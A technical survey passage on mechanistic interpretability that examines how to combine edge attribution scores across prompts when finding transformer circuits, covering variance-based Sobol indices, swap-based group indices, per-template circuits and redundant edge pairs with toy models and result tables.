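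Because some terms are now correlated, the output's variance includes their covariances. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, add these to the indices:

$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u) + \sum_v \mathrm{Cov}(f_u, f_v)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The sum runs over every group $v$ that neither contains $u$ nor lies inside it. The indices of all groups add up to one, as they do for independent inputs.

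For example, suppose that $D$ and $E$ agree on 90% of prompts instead of all of them. Their correlation is then 0.8 and the variance of $Y$ is 16.39. Each has an index of $(4 + 3.2)/16.39 = 0.44$, where 4 is the variance of its own term and 3.2 is the covariance. $A$ and $R$ have indices of 0.06 each. This method divides the variance that occurs across the dataset, without creating new combinations of values. However, an index can be negative, which is hard to interpret as a share of variance. If the metric were $2D - E$, with the same correlation, $E$'s index would be $-1/3$.

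The method has no unique answer when one variable determines another. If $D$ and $E$ are always equal, then $4D$, $4E$ and $2D + 2E$ are the same function, so the data can't determine how to split the credit. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decomposition is unique if no group of variables fully determines another and if their dependence doesn't come too close to this. Transformers violate the first condition, because the edges from the input embeddings determine the value of every later edge.

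The terms are also hard to compute. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls this an open problem for dependent inputs, where the terms have no closed formula. Ferrere and colleagues reduce the problem to estimating coefficients for an explicit set of functions. On the datasets they tried, single variables and pairs often captured most of the variance. But their result requires every combination of values within a box to have at least some minimum probability density, which is impossible for edges that determine one another.

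Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, separate the variance that a variable originates from the variance it inherits. They compare this to a relay race, in which a runner who receives the baton late isn't responsible for the whole delay. They apply the idea only to a network's input features, each of which has some independent noise. A transformer's internal components have no such noise once the prompt is fixed, so applying the same method to them would attribute all the variance to the prompt and none to any later edge.

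### Random masks on one prompt

Another option is to vary quantities that are independent of each other, rather than measure how the edges vary across the dataset. Fel and colleagues did this by applying random masks to image regions. Each region gets its own independent random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, and its pixels $x_i$ become $M_i x_i + (1 - M_i)\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed value such as black. Ordinary Sobol indices then apply, because the inputs to the decomposition are the mask values rather than the pixels.

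For a circuit, the simplest version is an on-off mask. Each edge independently carries its clean value or its corrupted value, with equal probability. On a prompt where $R$ is inactive, the toy models then give these indices:

| Model | Edge | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A + 2BC + 10R$ | $A$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | $B$ or $C$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $A + 2D + 2E + 10R$ | $A$ | 0.111 | 0.111 |
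| | $D$ or $E$ | 0.444 | 0.444 |

These two models have identical tables of edge scores, and $D$ and $E$ are always equal on real prompts. The masks still distinguish the models because masking changes several edges at once.

The masks solve the mathematical problem but still create unnatural combinations. In the second model, they make $D$ and $E$ differ half the time. They measure how much each edge matters on one prompt when a random half of the others are corrupted, which may be far from the model's normal working conditions.

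Each prompt also has its own set of indices, so the researcher still has to combine them over the dataset. On the 1% of prompts where $R$ is active, it accounts for 83% of the variance. $R$'s average share over all prompts is 0.008, about a twenty-fourth of $A$'s. Averaging the variances before dividing raises this ratio to a quarter, because prompts with a large total variance then count for more.

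### Swapping components between similar prompts

A third approach picks the donor at random from prompts that resemble the original, in the hope that the borrowed value will fit better with the model's other activations. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), researchers began taking values from other prompts partly because zeros and dataset averages push a model too far from activations that can occur. With a similar donor, the experiment measures how much the metric depends on the remaining differences between the two prompts.

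*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) uses this idea to build a variance index for transformers, called Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD). IGSD divides the model into one attention group and one MLP group per layer, which gives 24 groups in GPT-2 small and 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It intervenes only on the vector that a group adds to the residual stream at the prompt's last token. The metric $Y$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

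To find a donor, they describe each prompt by its value of $Y$ and by how strongly each layer directly affects the answer's logit. They pick the donor from the ten prompts closest by this description. They then run the original prompt twice more for each group $g$, once with the donor's vector in place of the group's own and once with a vector of zeros. This gives two indices and a contrast:

$$T_{\text{swap}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap},g})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_{\text{zero}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero},g})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta(g) = T_{\text{swap}}(g) - T_{\text{zero}}(g)$$

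If $\delta$ is positive, the wrong vector does more damage than no vector, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the group carries content the task requires. If $\delta$ is negative, they conclude that later computation depends on the group's presence but is less sensitive to its content.

The experiments used 500 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks: factual recall, IOI, and induction (continuing a repeated sequence). The clearest result came from factual recall in GPT-2 small. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's top answer is "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" dropped "Yahoo" to 95th place. Over the whole task, the first MLP had the highest swap index of the 24 groups, at 0.181, and ranked first with every random seed. It ranked much lower on three standard scores: 11th by direct effect on the logits, 9th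 by zero ablation and 13th by AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' gradient method.

The pattern depended on the task. On IOI, the attention groups in the tenth and eleventh layers had the largest positive contrasts, 0.446 and 0.237, while the first MLP had a contrast of $-0.122$. In Qwen, the first attention group had the largest swap effect on factual recall, but its contrast was strongly negative. An early component therefore ranked first in both models, but only GPT-2's was a carrier of content by Guo and colleagues' criterion. Qwen's first MLP fits that description better, with a swap index 5.37 times its zero index.

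### Subjects, relations and later layers

To find out what the first MLP carries, Guo and colleagues chose donors that shared either the subject of the fact or its relation, such as "is a citizen of". They used 141 pairs of prompts for each condition:

| Donor | Swap index, first MLP | Swap index, tenth-layer attention |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
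| Same relation | 0.081 | little changed |

Keeping the relation fixed removed most of the first MLP's effect, while keeping the subject fixed removed most of the tenth layer's effect. Among the individual heads swapped in the last three layers, the one with the highest index was a head that earlier work had identified as retrieving facts. This match is a good sign that the method finds real mechanisms.

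The result for the first MLP may have a simpler explanation, though. At the last token, this MLP receives only that token and whatever a single attention layer has brought in, so swapping its output may do little more than replace the final word of the prompt, such as "by" with "in". This would produce the same numbers, because the final word varies with the relation far more than with the subject. Testing donors with a different relation but the same final word would help settle the question.

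Guo and colleagues then checked whether the swapped vector reached the output directly or through later layers. They swapped the first MLP's output while holding the late attention and MLP groups at their clean values, and computed how much of the squared change in the metric this undid. If the vector went straight to the output along the residual stream, holding the later groups fixed would undo none of the change. It undid 82% (95% confidence interval 77% to 86%). Late MLPs alone accounted for 57 percentage points, late attention for 17, and the remaining 8 were shared. Most of the effect therefore passes through later layers, as one would expect whether the first MLP carries the relation or just the last word.

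### What an index above one reveals

A true total index can't exceed one, so when a group's estimate does, Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that something has gone wrong and don't interpret it. In GPT-2 small this happened for 3 of the 72 combinations of group and task, all in the first layer. In one induction example, the model gave the right continuation, "refining", a probability of 0.81. When the first MLP's output was swapped, "refining" fell to 3,408th place, which looks more like a breakdown than a change of content.

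An index below one provides much less reassurance. In the second toy model, $D$'s index from random donors is only 0.222, although every swap that changes $D$ creates an impossible combination. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output on factual recall with Gaussian noise, the index was 0.101, far below the warning level.

Choosing similar donors may not have helped much either. As they varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 100, and then chose donors at random, the first MLP's index stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 with no clear trend. Its high rank therefore doesn't depend on the matching, but nor is there evidence that the matching made the swaps more natural. In theory, the error in their index is at most

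$$\frac{16B\varepsilon_{\text{int}} + 3\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}}{v_0},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the outputs, $v_0$ is a lower limit on their variance, $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ measures how far a swap is from an ideal replacement, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$ measures how far the groups are from independent. Better matching reduces only $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$. Guo and colleagues tested the bound on a small synthetic network where they could estimate both errors, but they have no such estimates for GPT-2 or Qwen.

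*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks for unnatural activations more directly. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's normal activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread in each direction, is above 2. The threshold would have to rise with the number of dimensions, since ordinary draws from a 768-dimensional Gaussian typically have a distance of about 28. The check would also be more useful on the activations downstream of the swap, because a donor's vector is always a natural value for its own component but may form an unnatural combination with the other components.

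### Swapping or squaring?

The zero index is not a total index, because zero is a fixed value and not an independent draw. This makes the contrast $\delta$ harder to interpret. In the toy model, replacing $A$ with values from random donors gave a mean squared effect of 2, but setting $A$ to zero always changes the metric by 1, which gives a mean squared effect of 1. The same factor of two applies to any component with a linear effect that averages to zero over the dataset. The first MLP's swap index was 2.31 times its zero index, only slightly above that factor.

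Guo and colleagues' theory leads to much the same reading. Under their assumptions, $\delta$ is positive when the part of a component's effect that varies between prompts outweighs the part that stays constant. They also repeated the comparison with the component's average output in place of zero, and $\delta$ was still positive for the first MLP and the tenth-layer attention group. But using the average removes the constant part, so with linear effects and random donors $\delta$ would be positive for every component whose effect varies. The agreement between the two comparisons therefore only weakly supports their interpretation.

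The first MLP's jump in rank may also have less to do with swapping than with how the scores are combined. Its zero index was about 0.078. Every other group's swap index was at most about 0.06, and no group's zero index exceeded its swap index by more than 0.007, so every other group's zero index was below 0.078. The first MLP therefore ranks first under zero ablation too if the effects are squared. The zero-ablation ranking that placed it ninth probably used the average drop in the metric, since that is how Guo and colleagues define this ranking in a later experiment. Effects of opposite sign could then cancel.

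Cancellation between prompts can't explain the low rank from AtP\*, because Guo and colleagues took the absolute value for each prompt before averaging. One possible reason is that gradients underestimate the effect of a full swap. Another is that squaring gives extra weight to large effects, and the first MLP's effects were uneven. Its index was 0.93 on prompts about who owns something, but at most 0.10 for half of the 22 relations with enough prompts to measure.

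### From a ranking to a circuit

A new ranking is only an improvement if it leads to a better circuit. Guo and colleagues tested this by keeping the highest-ranked groups in GPT-2 small and setting the others to zero at the last token. They measured how often the model still preferred the right answer, which the full model did 91.2% of the time, and what fraction of the average logit difference remained:

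| Groups kept | Ranking | Accuracy | Logit difference retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Swap index | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| 2 | Zero ablation | 57.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | Random | 59.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | Swap index | 75.4% | 50.2% |
| 4 | Zero ablation | 78.0% | 44.9% |
| 4 | Random | 63.1% | 35.6% |
| 8 | Swap index | 81.6% | 76.4% |
| 8 | Zero ablation | 81.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 | Random | 67.7% | 40.0% |

The swap index did much better than zero ablation with two groups, but the zero-ablation ranking was no better than chance at that size. Zero ablation had the higher accuracy with four groups, and the two were nearly equal with eight. The swap index retained more of the logit difference at every size. The test didn't compare these rankings with AtP\* or any other gradient method, and all the groups kept working normally at earlier tokens. The results are modest evidence that the swap index finds useful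 components.

A group combines all the heads of a layer and sends its output to every later component, so its index can't show which individual edges matter. No published work appears to have divided a metric's variance among the edges of a transformer circuit, or compared the resulting edge ranking with EAP-IG on faithfulness.

Every edge's total index in IGSD has the same denominator, so ranking edges by it is the same as ranking them by their mean squared effect with random donors. Any advantage over the usual method must therefore come from squaring the effects, using random donors, or both. To separate these two choices, a researcher could compute EAP-IG scores once with designed corrupted prompts and once with random donors, then rank the edges by signed mean and by mean square in each case. Ranking each set of scores both ways requires no extra passes through the model.

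The same greedy procedure would then be used to build circuits from all four rankings, at the same sizes, including small ones. CMD would be a fairer test than CPR, because squaring discards the signs that CPR rewards. The circuits would also need testing on new prompts, one at a time, so that opposite errors couldn't cancel. Each circuit should be tested with both kinds of replacement value, since a ranking made with one kind might do better when tested with that kind. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, would be convenient for this experiment because it already combines many discovery algorithms and ways of evaluating circuits.

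## Keeping separate circuits for separate kinds of prompt

Signed means, absolute values and variance indices all give each edge one number for the whole dataset. A researcher could instead sort the prompts into kinds, average the scores within each kind, and keep a separate circuit for each. An edge's scores may differ between prompts because the model handles those prompts with different mechanisms, and an average over all of them may then not describe any mechanism the model uses.

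### Spread between groups and within groups

Suppose group $g$ contains a share $w_g$ of the prompts, and an edge's scores in that group have mean $\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$. If $\mu$ is the edge's mean over all prompts, a one-way analysis of variance splits the spread of its scores exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_e) = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g - \mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

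This works because each score's difference from $\mu$ is its difference from its group's mean plus that mean's difference from $\mu$. Squaring this sum produces cross terms, which add up to zero within each group.

For the four-edge model with designed corruption, two ways of grouping the prompts give these results:

| Edge | Total variance | Between groups, by sign of $BC$ | Within groups, by sign of $BC$ | Between groups, by $R$ | Within groups, by $R$ |
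|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ or $C$ | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| $R$ | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Grouping by the sign of $BC$ makes all of $B$'s spread between-group spread. The signed mean of $B$ is then $+4$ in one group and $-4$ in the other, and nothing cancels within either group. Grouping by $R$ doesn't reduce the cancellation in $B$, so a grouping that works for one edge can be useless for another.

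The group means also show how much an overall average depends on the mix of prompts. $B$'s signed mean is zero only because the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If 60% of prompts had $BC = +1$, the signed mean would be 0.8 for the same model.

Averaging the absolute values of the group means gives a compromise between two earlier rules:

$$|\mu| \;\le\; \sum_g w_g|\mu_g| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |s_e(x_i)|$$

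The middle expression equals the absolute signed mean when there is a single group, and the mean absolute score when each prompt is its own group. A few large groups can combine the advantages of both. For example, noisy gradients gave an idle edge a mean absolute score of 0.4, which wrongly put it above $R$. With two groups of 500 prompts, the errors mostly cancel within each group, so the idle edge's score falls to about 0.02, while $B$ keeps its score of 4.

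Clear group means don't prove that there are two mechanisms. The toy model computes the same formula on every prompt, yet signed ranking puts $B$ and $C$ at the top of one group's circuit and the bottom of the other's. Ranking by absolute value gives both groups the same circuit. The grouping correctly describes when $B$ helps, but we would need other evidence to show that the model computes something different in each group.

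### Templates for the same task

Wu and colleagues looked for such differences between sentence templates. Their subject–verb agreement dataset has 15 templates, each in a singular and a plural version. They used their conductance-based method to score the edges on each of 1,000 prompts, and built a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging the scores. They then measured the Jaccard overlap between circuits, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

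In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also varied with the template on IOI and on the greater-than task, where the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Pythia-160M showed the same dependence on templates.

Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers are wrong to assume each task has one circuit. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also argue that a model with a separate circuit for each template has learned redundant algorithms.

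The results on agreement may have a less troubling explanation, which is that the corrupted prompts change words in different positions. In some templates, such as "The teachers the parent", the changed word is the last one before the verb. In others, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", it is near the start, so attention heads have to carry the information forward. Even a model with one general rule for agreement might use different edges in the two cases. Comparing only templates that change a word in the same place would show how much of the difference remains.

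These two prompts also appear in a test of whether circuits transfer. Their circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard overlap of 0.126, so they share about 164 edges. On the "teachers" prompt, the metric is 0.120 for the full model and $-0.224$ with the circuit from the "senators" prompt. A circuit that did nothing would also give a negative value, because every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt, which favours the other verb form. The result therefore shows that the circuit fails to transfer, but it doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' claim that the circuit pushes the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. The "teachers" circuit transferred fairly well to the "senators" prompt, where it gave 0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model.

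Wu and colleagues tested whether a simpler model would use the same circuit for every template. They used weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to be zero. The tasks were closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark and continuing Python code correctly after "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the edges.

| Model | Average overlap between templates, quotation marks | Average overlap between templates, else/elif |
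|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights is the closest match to the dense model in test loss, and its circuits overlap no more than the dense model's. Overlap rises as the sparse models get sparser, but it rises about as much between the two different tasks as between templates for quotation marks. The sparser models may therefore just be using each component for more jobs. Still, none of these overlaps is close to zero. Two random circuits of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.03, and an overlap of 0.31 means two equally large circuits share almost half their edges.

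### What an edge carries, and where

Jaccard overlap only counts edges, so it can't detect a change in the information that an edge carries. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace this information for one prompt at a time, with a method called ACC++. It explains why an attention head attends from one token to another:

1. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix that the head uses to compare tokens into separate directions.
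2. The output of every earlier component is projected onto each direction. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Integrated gradients rank the candidates by their effect on the head's attention to that token.
4. The method removes candidates from the top of the ranking until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.

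Tracing starts at the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards. It takes one forward pass and needs no corrupted prompt, so every prompt gets its own circuit and scores can't cancel between prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges.

These circuits form distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, a circuit's cluster depends heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it depends on smaller changes in wording. The same heads receive different signals in different clusters, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. Franco and colleagues found something similar in a four-language version of the task, where the components were largely the same across languages but the signals were often specific to one language.

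Two prompts can use the same components in different ways. The method is better at detecting differences between signals than at explaining them, since automatically written descriptions passed a test of fit for only 63% of signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. It also defines a signal by its effect on attention rather than on the metric, although removing signals often changed performance on IOI.

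Edges can also play different roles at different positions in a prompt. To separate these roles, Haklay and colleagues give every component a separate copy at each token position and add edges for attention between positions. They then sum an edge's scores within each labelled span of text, average the totals over prompts, and build one circuit on the spans. On the greater-than task, these circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from counting an edge separately at each position, since an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position.

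The choice of labels matters. A language model prompted to propose labels for the greater-than task put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while human labels separated the last two digits, which determine the answer. When Haklay and colleagues also gave the language model the tokens that most affected the network being studied, it separated the last two digits too, and its labels led to circuits about as faithful as those from human labels.

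All prompts in a dataset must have the same spans in the same order, so if the labels mark which name is the right answer, prompts that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate circuits. This split happens to match a difference in name order that affects GPT-2. Even with labelled spans, attributions from different prompts can cancel, because the averaging keeps their signs.

### One circuit for two tasks

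A high faithfulness score can't show whether a circuit contains one mechanism or several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks in equal parts. One was addition. The other was entity binding, where a prompt such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" ends by asking what one of the boxes contains. These are the results for EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B:

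| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

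The averaging kept both mechanisms. An edge that scores $+4$ on one task and zero on the other has a mean of 2, which may be enough to keep it in the circuit. So when two mechanisms mostly use different edges, averaging can put both in one circuit without showing which edges belong to which mechanism. A reader might then try to explain the whole circuit as a single algorithm.

The same study then compared variants of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. For each of 136 pairs of variants in three models, it tested whether the circuit from one variant worked on the other. It counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the variation expected from resampling the test prompts.

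| Result | Pairs of variants | Median overlap of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within a task, and all come from IOI or entity binding. The 86 pairs with one-way transfer are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and more, or the two may have different mechanisms that partly overlap. Edge overlap was almost the same whether one circuit transferred or both did, so it is a poor substitute for testing transfer directly.

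### Different edges, one mechanism

The strongest evidence against keeping many separate circuits comes from the copying experiment by Makou and colleagues. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors, and then the first five tokens again. The model has to continue with the target. Makou and colleagues drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, drawing new tokens each time.

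In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, which made the circuits look specialised. The difference was larger than chance would explain, but it was tiny. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Repeating the extraction with new tokens from the same band would have produced nearly all of the variation seen between bands.

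Several further tests supported a single mechanism:

- When added to the edges shared by all five conditions, edges found in only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered practically all of the circuits' accuracy.
- Also in those models, swapping the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands transferred the answer at least 94% of the time, just as it did within a band.

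A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions with the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

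The experiment changes which tokens appear in a prompt but not its structure, so it can't rule out separate mechanisms for different templates. But it shows that neither different edges nor one-way transfer is enough to establish that the mechanisms are separate. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands had an accuracy of only 72% on the rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits from rare tokens contained more edges. Some of the 86 one-way pairs in the comparison of task variants could have a similar explanation, so it is important to test circuits at several sizes.

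Token position remains a weakness, because a transferred circuit includes its edges at every position and may work even if two bands use the same edge in different places. When Makou and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores separately for each position, they found that summing the signed scores across positions cancelled 7–13% of their total absolute size. This loss is modest, but the task leaves little room for cancellation, since the clean and corrupted prompts differ at only five positions and the last of these accounts for 64–74% of the attribution. The 17.1% difference that Haklay and colleagues found on IOI is not directly comparable, because it measures how many of the top-ranked edges change when cancellation is prevented. A small loss of total size could still move important edges down the ranking. The positions that mattered also differed slightly between bands, though nobody has tested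 whether this affects performance.

### Choosing the groups

Explainable machine learning has a systematic way to look for groups. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one input feature varies. If the feature raises some predictions and lowers others, the curve can be almost flat. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) presents GADGET, a method that splits the data into regions where the feature's effects agree more closely and draws a curve for each region. In a simulated example, one feature had opposite effects in different regions because it interacted with another feature, and these effects appeared in the regional curves but not in the global one.

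In the toy model, raising $B$ from $-1$ to $+1$ changes the metric by $4C$. The global effect is zero, but splitting the prompts by $C$ gives regional effects of $+4$ and $-4$. The size of the effect credited to $B$ depends on the convention. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* explains that partial dependence attributes the whole interaction to each feature, while Shapley values divide it between them, which halves the slopes. Like patching, partial dependence can create unrealistic combinations of values if the features are correlated.

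Before applying this to patching scores, the researcher needs to separate prompts by whether corruption raises or lowers $B$. The score for $B$ is $4BC$, because corruption does both across the dataset. Splitting by $B$ or $C$ alone therefore leaves scores of both $+4$ and $-4$ in each group, so a search that tries one split at a time would find no improvement and stop. But if the researcher keeps only prompts where corruption lowers $B$, the score becomes $4C$, and splitting by $C$ works. For subject–verb agreement, this means analysing pairs that change a singular subject to a plural separately from pairs that do the reverse.

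If nobody knows which property of a prompt matters, prompts can be grouped by their scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* clusters prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then runs an ordinary circuit-finding method on each cluster. The clusters' circuits had distinct patterns of faithfulness. The study treats the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is sensible because clustering produces groups even when the data has no real ones.

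This can be very misleading. Suppose an edge's scores are pure noise, normally distributed around zero, and a researcher puts the positive scores in one group and the negative scores in the other. The grouping then accounts for 64% of the variance ($2/\pi$), and the groups have clearly different means, with opposite signs. Two random groups of 500 prompts each would account for only 0.1% on average. Clustering on thousands of edges at once reduces the influence of any one edge's noise, but the groups will still fit the scores that produced them better than they fit new ones.

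The remedy is to choose the groups on one set of prompts and test them on another. This needs a rule for assigning new prompts to groups that doesn't use the score being tested, such as one based on the prompt's wording. If the groups are real, the edge's mean score in each group should keep its sign on the new prompts, and the variance between groups should be much larger than when the group labels are shuffled.

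That would establish that the edge's effect depends on the kind of prompt. To justify separate circuits, the researcher should also extract several circuits from each group and test every circuit on every group. If circuits transfer between groups about as well as between repeated samples from the same group, there is little reason to keep them separate. These tests must keep only the selected edges. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components raised the accuracy of their shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, which is enough to make an incomplete circuit look faithful.

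### Prompts of an unseen kind

When each kind of prompt has its own circuit, it is unclear how to handle a prompt that belongs to none of the groups. An overall average has the same problem, but it is easier to miss because the average always provides a circuit.

A circuit may fail more badly the more a new prompt differs from the prompts used to find it. On entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Faithfulness fell further as the positions moved apart, and the overlap of edges dropped from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. A researcher could therefore reasonably reuse a circuit from a very similar group of prompts, but would have less reason to trust it on an unfamiliar sentence structure.

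One way to test for this problem is to leave out a whole template, find circuits from the others, and measure their faithfulness on the missing one. Splitting the dataset at random doesn't test for it, because every template then appears in both halves. Repeating the test for each template estimates how well the circuits will work on new templates of a similar variety. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity of template circuits to predict how reliably an intervention will work, but leaving templates out measures this more directly.

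More groups also mean fewer prompts in each. If 1,000 prompts cover 30 versions of the agreement templates equally, each version has about 33. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation of 4 within each version, the standard error of the mean rises from 0.13 for the whole dataset to 0.7 for a single version. It is therefore better to start with a few broad groups and split a group only when its circuit fails on some of the prompts in that group.

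## Edges that work only together or replace one another

Sorting prompts into kinds doesn't help if an edge's effect depends on what the other edges carry. If a model needs two edges together, patching either one in a clean run lowers the metric, so both get a score. But if either edge is enough, patching one leaves the metric unchanged because the other is still intact, so neither gets a score.

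### A redundant pair

Let two edges carry $D_1$ and $D_2$, both 1 on every clean prompt and 0 on every corrupted one, and let the metric be

$$Y = 3\max(D_1, D_2)$$

The metric is 3 on clean prompts. Corrupting either edge alone leaves it at 3, while corrupting both lowers it to 0. Both columns of the score table therefore contain only zeros, so the signed mean, mean absolute score and mean square are also zero. Taking absolute values or squares stops effects from cancelling, but it can't recover an effect that appears only when both edges are corrupted.

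The effect does appear under random masks that corrupt each edge independently with probability 1/2, because the other edge then varies too. $Y$ is 3 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 27/16. The expected metric is 3 if $D_1 = 1$ and 1.5 if $D_1 = 0$. The variance of these expectations is 9/16, so the first-order index of $D_1$ is 1/3. The variance due to $D_1$ is 9/4 if $D_2 = 0$ and zero if $D_2 = 1$. The average is 9/8, so the total index is 2/3.

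The next table compares this pair with a pair of edges that works only together and a pair whose effects add. "Restoring" means putting one clean value into a corrupted run.

| Metric | Drop from corrupting one edge | Drop from corrupting both | Rise from restoring one edge | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\max(D_1, D_2)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $3\min(D_1, D_2)$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
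| $1.5D_1 + 1.5D_2$ | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The indices detect the redundant pair, but they have the same values for the pair that works only together. Variance can therefore show that two edges interact, but not whether they replace or require each other.

EAP-IG can also find redundant edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a smooth version of the redundant pair, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - D_1 - D_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplied by 3, it matches the first row of the table. Its gradient is zero on the clean prompt, so EAP scores both edges zero. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path on which both edges rise together, and the metric increases over the first half of that path. With enough steps, each edge scores 1.5, which adds up to the correct joint effect of 3. The other two metrics in the table also give 1.5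 per edge (writing the minimum as a product), so EAP-IG finds the edges in all three cases, but its scores don't distinguish the cases.

### Patching in both directions

Corrupting edges in a clean run (noising) misses redundant edges, while restoring them in a corrupted run (denoising) misses edges that the model needs jointly. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts edges into three kinds of logic gate by comparing a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately.

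They tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed, since an edge with a large effect would have entered the noising circuit. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same known function, while AND gates typically combined heads with different functions, which is better evidence that the labels are meaningful.

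The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ordinary additive edges that the denoising circuit is too small to include, so these edges look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee a correct label.

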